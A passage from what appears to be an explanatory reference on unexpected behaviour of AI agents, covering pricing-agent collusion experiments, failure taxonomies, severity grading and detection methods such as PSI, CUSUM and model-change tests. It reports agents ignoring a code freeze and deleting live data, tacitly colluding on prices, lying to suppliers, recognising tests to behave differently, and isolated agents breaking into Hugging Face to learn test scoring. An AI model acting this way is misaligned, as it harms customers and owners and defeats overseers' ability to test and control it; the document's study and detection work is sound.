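| One told to value future profit, one told to consider only the current round | $1.62 | 10% |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | $1.58 | 7% |
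| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller version of the same model | $1.78 | 21% |

Differences in goals, data and type of program all weakened the effect, as the argument predicts, but differences in model size did not. The larger model settled on a high price early, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

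The team also tested larger markets and reported prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But these percentages compare every market with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. More sellers compete harder, which lowers the competitive price, so each larger market should be compared with its own.

| Number of sellers | Price the agents reached | Competitive price for that number | Above that competitive price |
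|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Collusion weakens with more than three sellers, and with five the agents never settled on a stable price. But customers paid about as much above the competitive price with four sellers as with two. The figure for five sellers is the lowest price in the final round, so the average customer may have paid more.

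When Keppo and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with GPT-5-mini, in five runs each, differences between the agents again lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Two identical agents that valued future profit charged 57% more than the competitive price, compared with 36% more when one agent considered only the current round and 42% more when one could not see its rival's prices. Prices in both mixed markets were higher than in markets with identical DeepSeek agents.

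Lee compared providers more directly, using the cheapest current models from four of them in markets with four sellers. Each combination of models ran 20 times for 200 rounds. When all four sellers used the same model, the index was 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.24 for a DeepSeek model and −0.15 for GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 nano scored low because it overpriced. Its average price was $2.62, well above the monopoly price of $2.05 for four sellers, so customers paid more than they would have under a cartel.

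The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that chance could explain. It reached 0.92 when two sellers used Gemini and two used Claude, higher than for either model alone. When each seller used a different model, it was 0.02, and half of the runs ended near the competitive price. Lee attributes much of this to the opening prices, which were $3.00 for every Gemini agent and $2.50 for every Claude agent. Prices fell for about 30 rounds, then these two models almost stopped reacting, so prices stayed where they were.

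Agents can also compete too hard. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated five firms that had to buy stock and pay running costs for a year. In their basic setting, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt after undercutting each other below cost, as did 67% of those run by GPT-5.4. The survivors then charged more than three times the cost of their goods. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and their prices settled at about twice cost. The researchers ran each setting only three times, but the contrast between models is large.

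Keppo and colleagues' reply therefore holds for many kinds of difference, including several that are common in practice. But it is less reassuring than it first seems, because some mixtures of agents raise prices and a company rarely knows what its competitors are running. Competitors may also choose the same popular model, or different models that make similar choices.

### Evidence from German petrol stations

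Field evidence on algorithmic pricing comes mostly from older software. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany. According to Lee and Keppo and colleagues, margins in local markets with two competitors rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

This matters because the customers and the money were real, and because tacit collusion would produce this pattern. A program that avoids price wars gains little if the station across the road keeps undercutting it. Keppo and colleagues take the result as a sign that competitors may need similar systems to coordinate. But the study does not show that petrol stations were running anything like a language model. Stations also choose when to adopt software, so something else may have raised margins where both competitors adopted it, though it would have to explain why margins did not rise where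 only one did.

*Institutional AI* reports that automated pricing is also common on Amazon's marketplace. Lee cites a 2022 study by Musolff that found price patterns there consistent with tacit collusion. There is no comparable evidence on language models yet. Keppo and colleagues note that companies have only recently begun to use them for pricing, citing Delta Air Lines, which announced in 2025 that it was using generative AI to set some domestic fares.

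### Competition law

Competition law in the major economies punishes agreements between competitors, and a high price alone does not prove one. If two companies' chatbots agreed by email to raise prices, the emails would be evidence. Tacit collusion, which involves no such agreement, is largely legal, according to the certification paper, even though it can harm customers just as much. The paper's example is a petrol station that silently copies the prices of the one across the road. The law has tolerated tacit collusion partly because people find it hard to sustain without communicating.

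Recent action in the United States has concentrated on cases with something more than parallel prices:

- The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents, over the sharing of data between competitors. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as experimental support for the theory behind the case.
- The Federal Trade Commission's complaint against Amazon covers pricing algorithms that, it alleges, coaxed competitors into raising their prices.
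- California's Assembly Bill 325, passed in 2025, helps plaintiffs who allege collusion but have no direct evidence of a conspiracy.

None of these clearly covers agents like those in Fish and colleagues' experiment, which used only prices that every seller could see and were not told to cooperate. The certification paper describes the measures as first steps, because the law still depends on evidence of intent. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior Justice Department official who warned in 2025 of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

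Even if the law did cover such agents, it would be hard to decide whom to blame. When Lee put two Gemini agents in a market with two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents kept their price up, at an average of $1.85, while the DeepSeek agents charged $1.79 and earned more. A regulator would find that the company that had raised prices gained relatively little, while a company that had only followed it gained more.

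### A proposal to certify pricing agents

The certification paper proposes that reasoning agents should pass a behavioural test before they may make decisions that affect markets. The testers would judge an agent by its prices and profits, regardless of its stated reasoning. It would have to price close to the competitive level, which would catch agents that score near zero because they charge too much. It would also have to face a range of opponents, including copies of itself and programs known to collude or compete. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so developers could not train models to pass them.

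A certificate would cover one set of instructions and lapse if the company changed them or trained the model further. This condition is sensible, given how much one sentence of instructions changed prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment. It would also be expensive, because companies often revise instructions and a provider can change a hosted model's serving system without telling them.

Critics could reply that the games are too artificial to justify such a rule. They could also argue that executives may lawfully watch a rival's prices and respond, so software should be free to do the same. The paper answers that the law tolerates this among people only because they rarely manage to collude without communicating, a limit that capable agents remove. That answer would be strong if agents colluded reliably, but the experimental results varied greatly between models and markets, and included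 ruinous price wars. They support testing individual agents more than presuming that every agent will collude.

Testing can also fail, because an agent might recognise a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending simulation, and price competitively only then. The paper compares this to Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. It predicts that neither an agent's prices nor its written reasoning would reliably reveal that it had recognised a test, and suggests looking for signs of this in the model's internal calculations. A regulator could do that only with access to the model itself, which the providers of the leading commercial models do not normally give their customers.

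## A taxonomy of unexpected behaviour

A company needs different precautions against a deleted database and a slow rise in prices. A taxonomy, or system for sorting things into kinds, is useful to the company if unexpected behaviours of the same kind have similar causes, can be detected in similar ways and need similar remedies. Sorting behaviours by what the customer sees does not group them this way.

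Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, but its chatbot tells a customer the limit is 60 days. This mistake could have several causes.

| What went wrong | What the shop would find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling picked an improbable answer | The chatbot gives the right limit in 199 of 200 repeats | Software that compares the figure with the policy before sending |
| The provider updated the model | Answers were right until the date of the update | Return to the earlier version or change the instructions |
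| The shop never supplied its returns policy | The policy is missing from the context | Add the policy |

Calling all of these hallucinations, as many developers would, would not help the shop choose a remedy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar argument for engineers. A failing tool calls for retries, poor reasoning for better prompts, and an endless loop for a hard limit in the software. The guide also warns that one visible failure often involves several types. For example, a tool may fail, the agent may reason badly while trying to recover, and the attempt may turn into a loop. A useful taxonomy therefore has to allow for cases with more than one cause.

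### What existing taxonomies sort by

In April 2025, Microsoft published a taxonomy of agent failures from its AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. It divides failures into security failures, which cause a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, and safety failures, which often harm users or society. A security failure occurs, for example, when an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do, and a safety failure when a system serves some users worse than others without being instructed to. The taxonomy also separates novel failures, which occur only in agents, from existing ones that agents make more likely or more serious, such as bias and hallucination.

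The second division helps a security team judge whether its current controls are enough, but neither division identifies a cause. When Replit's agent destroyed live data, the effect looked like a security failure. No attacker was involved, so a team that began by looking for one would have lost time.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) added seven categories after a year of tests on deployed systems. All seven concern attacks or information that helps an attacker, such as text on a screen that a person cannot read but an agent obeys. In the tests, red teamers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. They wore reviewers down with requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too small to review. Because red teamers imitate attackers, they are unlikely to find failures that involve no attack, such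 as a shop's agent giving too many refunds.

*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's taxonomy, which sorts risks by whether they originate in the input, inference (the process of producing an answer), the output or non-technical matters. Companies use it to decide which risks matter for a planned system, and IBM's tools link the risks to detectors and recommended actions. The Atlas lists hallucination as an output risk. In the shop's case, the error appears in the output but comes from sampling, an update or a missing document.

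Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classify failures in teams of agents in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They derived their categories from 150 records of agents at work and assembled more than 1,600 labelled records from seven software frameworks. The 14 failure modes fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. A failure's group suggests fairly directly how to repair it. But the taxonomy covers agents that work together on one task, so it doesn't naturally fit a coding agent working alone or the pricing agents of two competitors.

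*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) classifies behaviour by what a model appears to be aiming at. Its seven categories are reward hacking (exploiting a badly specified objective), deception, evaluation gaming, subverting controls, sabotaging research, influencing human decisions, and manipulating successor systems. The team, at Amazon, divided these into 20 subcategories and tested 11 open-weight models on 1,052 invented scenarios. For each scenario, one language model wrote a checklist of warning signs, and another judged which of them appeared in the answer and the reasoning. An answer counted as risky if the signs found made up more than 30% of the checklist by weight.

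The rates ranged from 14% for GLM-5 to 73% for Qwen3-235B. GLM-5's predecessor, GLM-4.7, had a rate of 71%, and Kumarage and colleagues do not know whether the newer model behaves better or recognises tests more often. The lowest average rate, 29%, came from scenarios designed to probe whether models notice that they are in a test, which fits the explanation that GLM-5 recognises tests more often. The models were tested without the filters and human oversight that companies usually add.

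All seven categories concern an agent pursuing aims that may conflict with its user's. Many unexpected behaviours involve no such aim. In the simulated vending market, agents made false claims about payments, but the judges rarely found evidence of intent to deceive. A company using only this taxonomy would have to classify those claims as deception or leave them out.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of the recent taxonomies, concentrates on what a person could do when an agent failed. The Carnegie Mellon University team collected 3,754 records from two public AI incident databases, selected 695 that involved people and deployed agents, and identified 12 failure modes in them. The modes fall into three stages: during the interaction, when something goes wrong, and over time. All 12 occurred both when the user took part in every step and when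 the agent led the work, but they took different forms. The agent was leading the work in 54 of the 60 incidents in which someone could see a problem but had no chance to stop it.

This taxonomy is based on real events, including several cases described earlier. Wang and colleagues use Replit as an example of insufficient control, PocketOS of no timely intervention, and Cursor's support bot of an unclear role. These labels describe what the user lacked, but do not explain why one agent ignored a freeze and another deleted a volume. The Replit and PocketOS deletions closely resemble each other but illustrate different modes, and an incident may belong to several modes. The counts cover only incidents that became public, so they do not show how often each kind occurs.

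All five taxonomies also cover only risks or failures. They omit unexpected behaviour that is harmless, such as giving the same correct reply in twenty different wordings, and behaviour that improves on the plan.

### A grid of baselines and sources

The grid below is this reference's own construction, drawn from the cases in the earlier sections. Nobody has tested it on a separate collection of incidents. Its columns are the three baselines: the system's past record, its written instructions and the owner's intent. Its rows are five sources of departures:

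- **Chance in sampling:** the same request would usually produce a different result.
- **Change upstream:** a provider altered the model, the product or the serving system.
- **A gap in what the model was told:** the context lacked a fact, a policy or a rule.
- **Pursuit of a goal:** the agent used means that its owner had not planned, to reach a goal that came from its instructions or its training.
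- **Interaction with other agents:** the result depended on how another agent responded.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) also sorts unintended harm by source, but divides it into failures of the agent, the operator and the environment. This division suits disputes over responsibility. The grid splits the causes more finely because chance and the pursuit of a goal both count as agent failures in that paper but need different remedies. The grid leaves out deliberate attacks, which Microsoft's taxonomy covers much better.

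Many cases depart from more than one baseline. This section lists each case under the baseline that would have made it easiest to detect, which is often the record because companies already keep logs.

| Source | Past record | Written instructions | Owner's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in sampling | Airline agent that settles the same request differently from run to run | Agent that breaks a no-deletion rule once in 10,000 sessions (invented) | Parcel agent that occasionally refunds the whole order (invented) |
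| Change upstream | GPT-4o's flattery, Claude's serving faults, Claude Code's decline, the goblins | ChatGPT answering with a model the user had not selected | None |
| Gap in what the model was told | None | Rules lost in compaction, Air Canada's chatbot | Cursor's device rule, the clinic's chatbot, tungsten cubes, onion contract |
| Pursuit of a goal | Boxes sent by taxi (invented) | Replit | PocketOS, airline workarounds, Claudius's concessions, lies to suppliers |
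| Interaction with other agents | Surcharge on urgent fish orders (invented) | Agents that follow a leader against a standard | Proposals to fix prices in the vending simulation |

The 80 versions of an answer about Richard Feynman belong in the top left cell, as do the research agents that reversed their conclusions on unchanged data. Rounding and server load, rather than sampling, caused the variation in the Feynman answers, but a customer would notice it in the same way, by repeating the request.

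The upstream row has no entry under intent because a changed model normally behaves differently from before, and a company with a good record of the earlier behaviour can see the difference. A company that signs up after the change has no such record, so it would have to judge the behaviour by its instructions or intent.

Most gaps, by contrast, exist from the first day, so the wrong answers become part of the record. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted a written policy, probably because its script was faulty or outdated, which is a gap in a broad sense. In the cases under intent, there was no such policy to contradict, and the systems lacked a fact, such as the cause of Cursor's logouts or the cost of a tungsten cube.

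The category "pursuit of a goal" includes both useful departures, such as the taxi delivery and perhaps the airline upgrades, and costly ones. The goal can come from training, as Claudius's goal of being helpful probably did when it gave discounts and refunds, or from instructions, as it did when Claude Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers.

The example of agents following a leader comes from another experiment by Huang and colleagues. When they designated one agent as an authority, the others consistently gave up plans that complied with the required standard and adopted the authority's position. A manager who read any single agent's instructions would not have expected this.

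### Cases that are hard to place

*AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures from the record of an agent's steps, offers questions that help with doubtful cases. They include whether the agent's goal matched the user's, whether it already had all the information it needed, and whether it skipped or replaced an action that a policy required. The question about information separates a gap from the pursuit of a goal. Lemkin had written his freeze into the conversation with Replit's agent, so the deletion belongs in the goal row. If compaction had removed the freeze from the context, the deletion would belong in the gap row. PocketOS is also a borderline case, because the agent apparently did not know that the volume held live data, but it could have checked or asked and acted without doing either.

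The Kiro incident could be classified in at least three ways. If the engineer approved the deletion, the engineer broke Amazon's rule that a second person must approve such changes, and the case falls outside a grid for AI behaviour. If Kiro went ahead alone to complete its repair, the case belongs with PocketOS. If nothing in Kiro's context showed that customers relied on the environment, the main source of the behaviour was a gap in its information.

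Wang and colleagues classify the Kiro deletion as an overextension of delegated authority. They say the agent inherited both the engineer's access and the engineer's place in the approval process, so a control meant to involve two people no longer depended on the judgement of either. This explains how the deletion got through, but not why the agent chose it. Amazon could probably settle that by publishing the approval log and the text in the agent's context. Until a company knows the source of the behaviour, its safest remedy is one that works for every plausible source. If the system had refused the change until a second person approved it, a careful reviewer could have stopped the deletion under all three readings.

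ChatGPT's flattery after the GPT-4o update belongs in different rows for different companies. For a business that used ChatGPT, it was a change upstream, but for OpenAI it belongs with the pursuit of a goal, because it resulted from training that rewarded users' approval too strongly. The business could only adjust its use of the product or wait, while OpenAI could change the reward.

Claudius's belief that it had met people in person departed from its record, but Anthropic does not know what started it, so the case fits a column of the grid but no row. The grid's most serious limitation is that it can miss the pricing agents' behaviour. Their high prices clearly arise from interaction, which gives them a row, but they can pass all three baselines and so may have no column. Only a comparison with the competitive price would expose them.

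Some unexpected behaviour will no doubt fit none of these categories. Srikumar, who leads the AI safety programme at the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that constraints work only for failures people can predict, and that monitoring exists for the rest. A company can still judge how serious unexpected behaviour is before it knows the cause.

### Severity by reversibility and reach

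Severity depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the effect and how many people it affects beyond those who chose to use the agent. Most published scales include both in some form. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's actions by reversibility, by whether the effect reaches beyond the user's own files and accounts, and by whether it gives somebody lasting access. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks twelve classes of action, from reading records, through drafting and writing internal notes, to moving money, filing reports with a regulator and creating further agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* adds the agent's autonomy and the chance of detecting a failure before it does harm. Autonomy and the chance of detection affect how likely harm is and how long it lasts, so a company should track them separately from how bad the effect is.

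"Reversible" needs a strict definition. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state was recorded in full, the person or system responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Lemkin's database seems to have met all three, because he could roll it back himself and nobody appears to have relied on the empty version. PocketOS met only the first. Its backups survived, but it needed Railway's help, and people had already arrived at rental desks to find their bookings missing.

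The third condition rules out undoing a disclosure. A company can delete an email from its own system, but the recipient has still read it. Restoring can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, deleting a table that an agent had added made the database look exactly as it had before, but also erased a row that someone else had entered in the meantime.

Waghmare and Sufi used these ideas to grade 536 tools that agents can use, on a scale from R0, for actions that only read, to R4, which includes sending anything to outsiders. They graded 203 tools above R0, 115 of them R4. These grades are drafts and depend on judgement. When one of them reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. Much of the disagreement came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse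 it.

The next table groups cases into three levels of each property. Wang and colleagues' collection includes two further examples. In one, an agent permanently deleted more than 200 emails from its user's inbox while she repeatedly told it to stop. In the other, an agent testing a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore their place.

| Who bears the effect | The company or user can undo it alone | It takes outside help or compensation | Nobody can undo it |
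|---|---|---|---|
| The company or user itself | Replit | Grigorev's erased website | The deleted emails |
| Customers or suppliers | Claude Code's lower default effort | PocketOS, Moffatt's fares | Conclusions customers drew from GPT-4o's flattery |
| Outsiders | None | Overcharges by pricing agents, if anyone detects them | The lost place on the waiting list |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by staff of the evaluation group METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a severe case. It reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to communicate, and that some 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how a test was scored.

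The two properties should not be combined into a single score. If a company numbered the levels from 1 to 3 and multiplied them, a permanent loss inside the company and an easily reversed effect on outsiders would both score 3, although the first calls for better backups and the second for a way to reach the people affected. The table also doesn't show the size of an effect, which can be small even when it is permanent, as with a lost place on a waiting list.

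A company can apply this measure before an agent acts. Microsoft recommends stricter approval for actions that are harder to reverse or that affect more people or systems. According to Partnership on AI, the need for real-time detection depends on an action's stakes, its reversibility and what the agent can do. The wholesaler's dispatch agent could then book a taxi for printer paper without asking, but would need approval before sending solvents.

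### Whether failures inside companies could add up

Most of the incidents described so far affected only one company and its customers. When many failures are independent, their total cost is steady and society can usually absorb it. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any given week. About ten would fail in an average week, and fewer than one week in 500 would have more than 20 failures. Insurers, repair firms and courts can plan for numbers like these.

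Failures at different companies are no longer independent when the companies depend on the same thing, such as a single hosted model. The shared fault can also lie in what an agent produces. Wang and colleagues describe an agent on Lovable, a platform that builds software from users' descriptions, which wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so that it blocked authorised users and admitted unauthorised ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Each owner had a small security fault, but an attacker could look for the same fault in all the applications.

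Unexpected behaviour can also arise when agents interact. Huang and colleagues simulated 15 risks of this kind, which they say cannot be predicted by examining one agent alone. In one simulation, agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time, and two of them sometimes gave each other priority while the rest waited. When the rules of a simulation rewarded exploitation, telling agents to be fair often failed to prevent it. In other simulations, agents kept following outdated instructions after conditions had changed, because none had the task of stopping to ask. These were small, artificial markets and teams, whereas real companies use a greater variety of systems and have people who can step in. The results therefore show that such failures can happen, but not how common they would be in companies.

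Who bears the loss from a failure probably matters as much as its mechanism. The deletion at PocketOS hurt the company, its customers and Railway's reputation, and Railway soon changed its software. Replit and Amazon also tightened their controls. A pricing agent that keeps margins high benefits its owner at customers' expense, so neither the owner nor the agent's supplier has the same reason to look for the problem. The same applies to a claims model that wrongly rejects small claims, if few customers object. Failures that hurt only outsiders can therefore last longer than those that hurt the owner, and can spread as other companies copy a profitable system.

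Wider harm is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for failures in single companies. It may well consist of small losses spread over many people, which would seldom appear in an incident database because no one loses enough to complain. Sharing records between companies would help to reveal a common cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious incidents, ideally with independent researchers. That proposal concerns the developers of AI models, so a company that only uses their agents would have to keep its own log, and it could record an overcharge only if it could notice it.

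## Methods for detecting unexpected behaviour

Every detection method compares some part of a system's behaviour with a baseline, and the choice of behaviour and baseline determines what the method can find. A company that compares this month's refunds with last quarter's may notice a slow rise, but only after paying many of them. A program that compares each refund with the price of the order can stop a single excessive payment, but it lets through unwanted refunds that don't exceed the order price, however many there are.

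| Method | What it examines | What it compares this with | When the result arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability index | The mix of decisions in a period | The mix in an earlier period | At the end of the period |
| Running total (CUSUM) | Each day's figure | The normal figure | Usually after several days |
| Fixed test questions | Answers to the same questions | Correct answers and earlier results | At the next scheduled run |
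| Model-change test | A hosted model's choice of next token | Its earlier choices | Within hours or days |
| Hard rule | One action | A written limit | Before the action |
| Step check | One step or its result | The user's request or the expected result | Just before or after the step |
| Grading model | An answer or a whole run | Written criteria | Usually afterwards |

### The mix of decisions

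Suppose a retailer's agent settles warranty claims by approving a repair, refunding the price or referring the claim to a human. The retailer can check whether the mix of decisions has changed with the population stability index (PSI). Banks use this index to check whether current loan applicants still resemble the people on whose data they built a credit-scoring model. If *q* is an outcome's share of decisions in the baseline period and *p* is its share now, the index is

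$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

| Decision | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a repair | 70% | 60% | 0.01542 |
| Refer to a human | 20% | 25% | 0.01116 |
| Refund the price | 10% | 15% | 0.02027 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.04685 |

The index is zero when nothing has changed. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measures of data quality in medical AI, gives the usual rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 is a very slight change and one above 0.2 is significant. The index here is about 0.047, so this change would raise no alarm, even though refunds have risen by half. If the agent settles 20,000 claims a month and an average refund costs $80, the retailer is paying an extra $80,000 a month.

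The index does not detect this because it measures change in the whole mix, and refunds are a small part of it. A rarer outcome can grow much faster and still go unnoticed, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% of decisions adds only about 0.006 to the index. The retailer would do better to track refunds separately and set the limit according to what a rise would cost. It also needs an alert for any kind of action missing from the baseline, because the formula would then divide by zero.

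The thresholds are conventions. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) lists stricter ones, under which 0.047 counts as moderate drift. It also shows that the index is the sum of two statistical divergences, that of the new mix from the old (0.024 here) and that of the old from the new (0.023). This doesn't show that 0.1 or any other value is the right limit.

A fixed limit also doesn't adjust for the number of decisions. If the true mix has not changed, a sample of 40 claims will produce an index of roughly 0.05 by chance, while 20,000 claims will produce about 0.0001. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) examine this weakness and the alternatives in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. A conventional significance test takes the sample size into account, but with very large samples it flags differences too small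 to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measuring the size of the change instead, for example by how far the two distributions overlap. In the retailer's case, they overlap by 90%.

They also warn that changes can cancel out. If one group of applicants becomes riskier and another safer, the average risk may stay the same. Similarly, an agent that becomes more generous to new customers and stricter with existing ones can keep the same overall refund rate, so the retailer should also compare each group's refund rate with its past rate.

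### Running totals for slow changes

A small, lasting rise may never produce a day that looks unusual. The statistician E. S. Page published a method for finding such changes in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It adds up how far each day's figure exceeds the normal one:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-\mu-k\right)$$

Here *x* is today's figure, *μ* is the normal figure, and *k*, called the slack, is a small allowance for chance. The total never falls below zero, so a month of low figures cannot offset a later rise. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a threshold, *h*.

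Suppose the retailer's agent settles 1,000 claims a day and normally refunds 10% of them. The retailer sets the slack at 0.5 percentage points and the threshold at 4.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds (% of claims) | 10.2 | 9.4 | 11.3 | 10.6 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4.2 |

The alarm goes off on day 8. A common daily limit of three standard deviations above normal (about 12.8% here) would not have been triggered on any of these days. With these settings, a lasting rise to 11% would take about eight days to detect on average, compared with about a month for the daily limit, and a false alarm would occur about once in 500 days.

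The total was last at zero on day 2, so the rise probably began on day 3. An engineer could look for an update or a new instruction from around that day. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which uses CUSUM to find attacks hidden in prompts, also dates the start of a change from the last time the total was at zero.

Every such detector raises more false alarms when it is set to react faster. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that, for a given rate of false alarms, no detector can beat a certain minimum delay, and that CUSUM gets closer to this minimum as false alarms become rarer. This result applies when the behaviour before and after the change is known. Both are easy to describe for a refund rate but not for a chatbot's free text, as *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*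 (2026) points out. The method in that paper learns what the change looks like from the data as they arrive.

A running total can also cover a single agent's run. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) scores how surprising several signals are at each step and adds up the scores, so an alarm can go off while the agent is still working.

### Comparing text and reasoning with the past

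An agent's reasons for its decisions can change while the mix of decisions stays the same. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, give the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but for different reasons than before. They propose turning each written explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers used to compare the meanings of texts. The company averages the embeddings from approved test runs and measures how far the average of recent embeddings has moved from that baseline.

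The method was tested only in a simulation, with 17 invented agents and artificial embeddings. It flagged all seven altered agents and none of the other ten, but the changes were large. The simulation is more useful as a warning about thresholds, because with a common way of setting the limit, the method flagged about 90% of the most important agents when nothing had changed, instead of the intended 5%.

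The error came from a difference in sample sizes. The limit was based on comparing two halves of a baseline of 500 explanations, but the live check compared all 500 with 100 recent ones. Chance variation in such a comparison grows with 1/*n* + 1/*m*, where *n* and *m* are the sample sizes. This is 0.008 for two samples of 250 but 0.012 for samples of 500 and 100, so the live check was noisier than the limit allowed for. Even with a correct limit, a stable result would not show that the real reasons had stayed the same, because an explanation can leave out what influenced the decision.

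Published accuracy figures for such tools need careful reading. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool that compares the user's requests to a coding agent with examples of good and bad working habits. The paper reports an AUC of 0.92 on 100 invented requests. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.84 before Wang added examples based on requests that the tool had misclassified in the same test, a problem Wang acknowledges. The abstract also gives 0.83 for separate, real requests, but according to the body of the paper, those results are still to come.

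### Fixed test questions

A company can also ask its system the same questions every week and compare the answers with correct ones and with earlier results. Records of everyday use can change simply because customers ask about different things. Keeping the test questions the same would reveal changes in the system itself.

Using the same questions each time makes a change in performance easier to detect. Suppose a claims agent answers 160 of 200 questions correctly one month (80%) and 152 the next (76%). If the questions were different each month, chance alone would often produce a gap this large. With the same questions, the company can compare the two answers to each one. If ten changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 4%, assuming both kinds of change were equally likely. The company should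 run the set several times before it starts comparing, because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another even when nothing has changed.

Companies can often afford to test their models regularly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a public project that ran a standard set of tests on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, which is little for an insurer whose agent handles thousands of claims. A long agent task costs much more to test than a short question, so a company might test a few long tasks each week and the rest before every planned upgrade.

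The test set reveals only the problems its questions cover. The company should therefore add a question after every reported incident, such as one about specialist qualifications for the cosmetic clinic's chatbot. If it replaces old questions instead, it can no longer compare new results with earlier ones.

### Tests of whether a hosted model has changed

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues developed a cheap test for unannounced changes to a provider's model. They send the model the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of the top tokens. These values vary slightly between requests, so the test compares the averages of two groups of replies.

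The team tested the method on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small models. The table also shows two other methods, with the cost of running each one every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fixed algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparing the wording of 50-token answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

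The algebra questions did almost as well as the new method, and running them once a week would cost about $2 a year. The log-probability test was much better at detecting very small changes, but only 23% of the services the team could reach returned log probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed this requirement by looking for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost equally probable. The request about Richard Feynman led to such a near-tie between "Queens" and "New York City". At temperature zero, most prompts give the same token every time, but a prompt with a near-tie sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and then only one of the two appears.

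The method sends each of five prompts to the model three times. If two tokens are equally likely as the answer to each prompt, the three answers to one prompt will all match a quarter of the time by chance, but this will happen on all five prompts only about one time in 1,000. In laboratory tests on altered versions of nine small models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year.

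Both teams also monitored live services. The log-probability test found 37 suspected changes in 189 services over more than four months, 34 of them in open-weight models. The near-tie test found eight lasting changes in 53 services over 23 days, nearly three times the rate. The teams monitored different services, so the rates are not directly comparable. Some detections may also be false alarms. Only one of the eight has direct confirmation, a public changelog in which the provider recorded replacing one Mistral model with another. When the first team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

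Neither test would reliably have found Anthropic's misrouted requests in early August 2025. Both use a small number of test requests, and few of these would have reached a fault that affected 0.8% of traffic. The near-tie test is also designed for very low temperatures, which some recent models do not let customers set. Where neither test works, a company can compare general features of the text it has collected, as *You've Changed* (2025) proposes.

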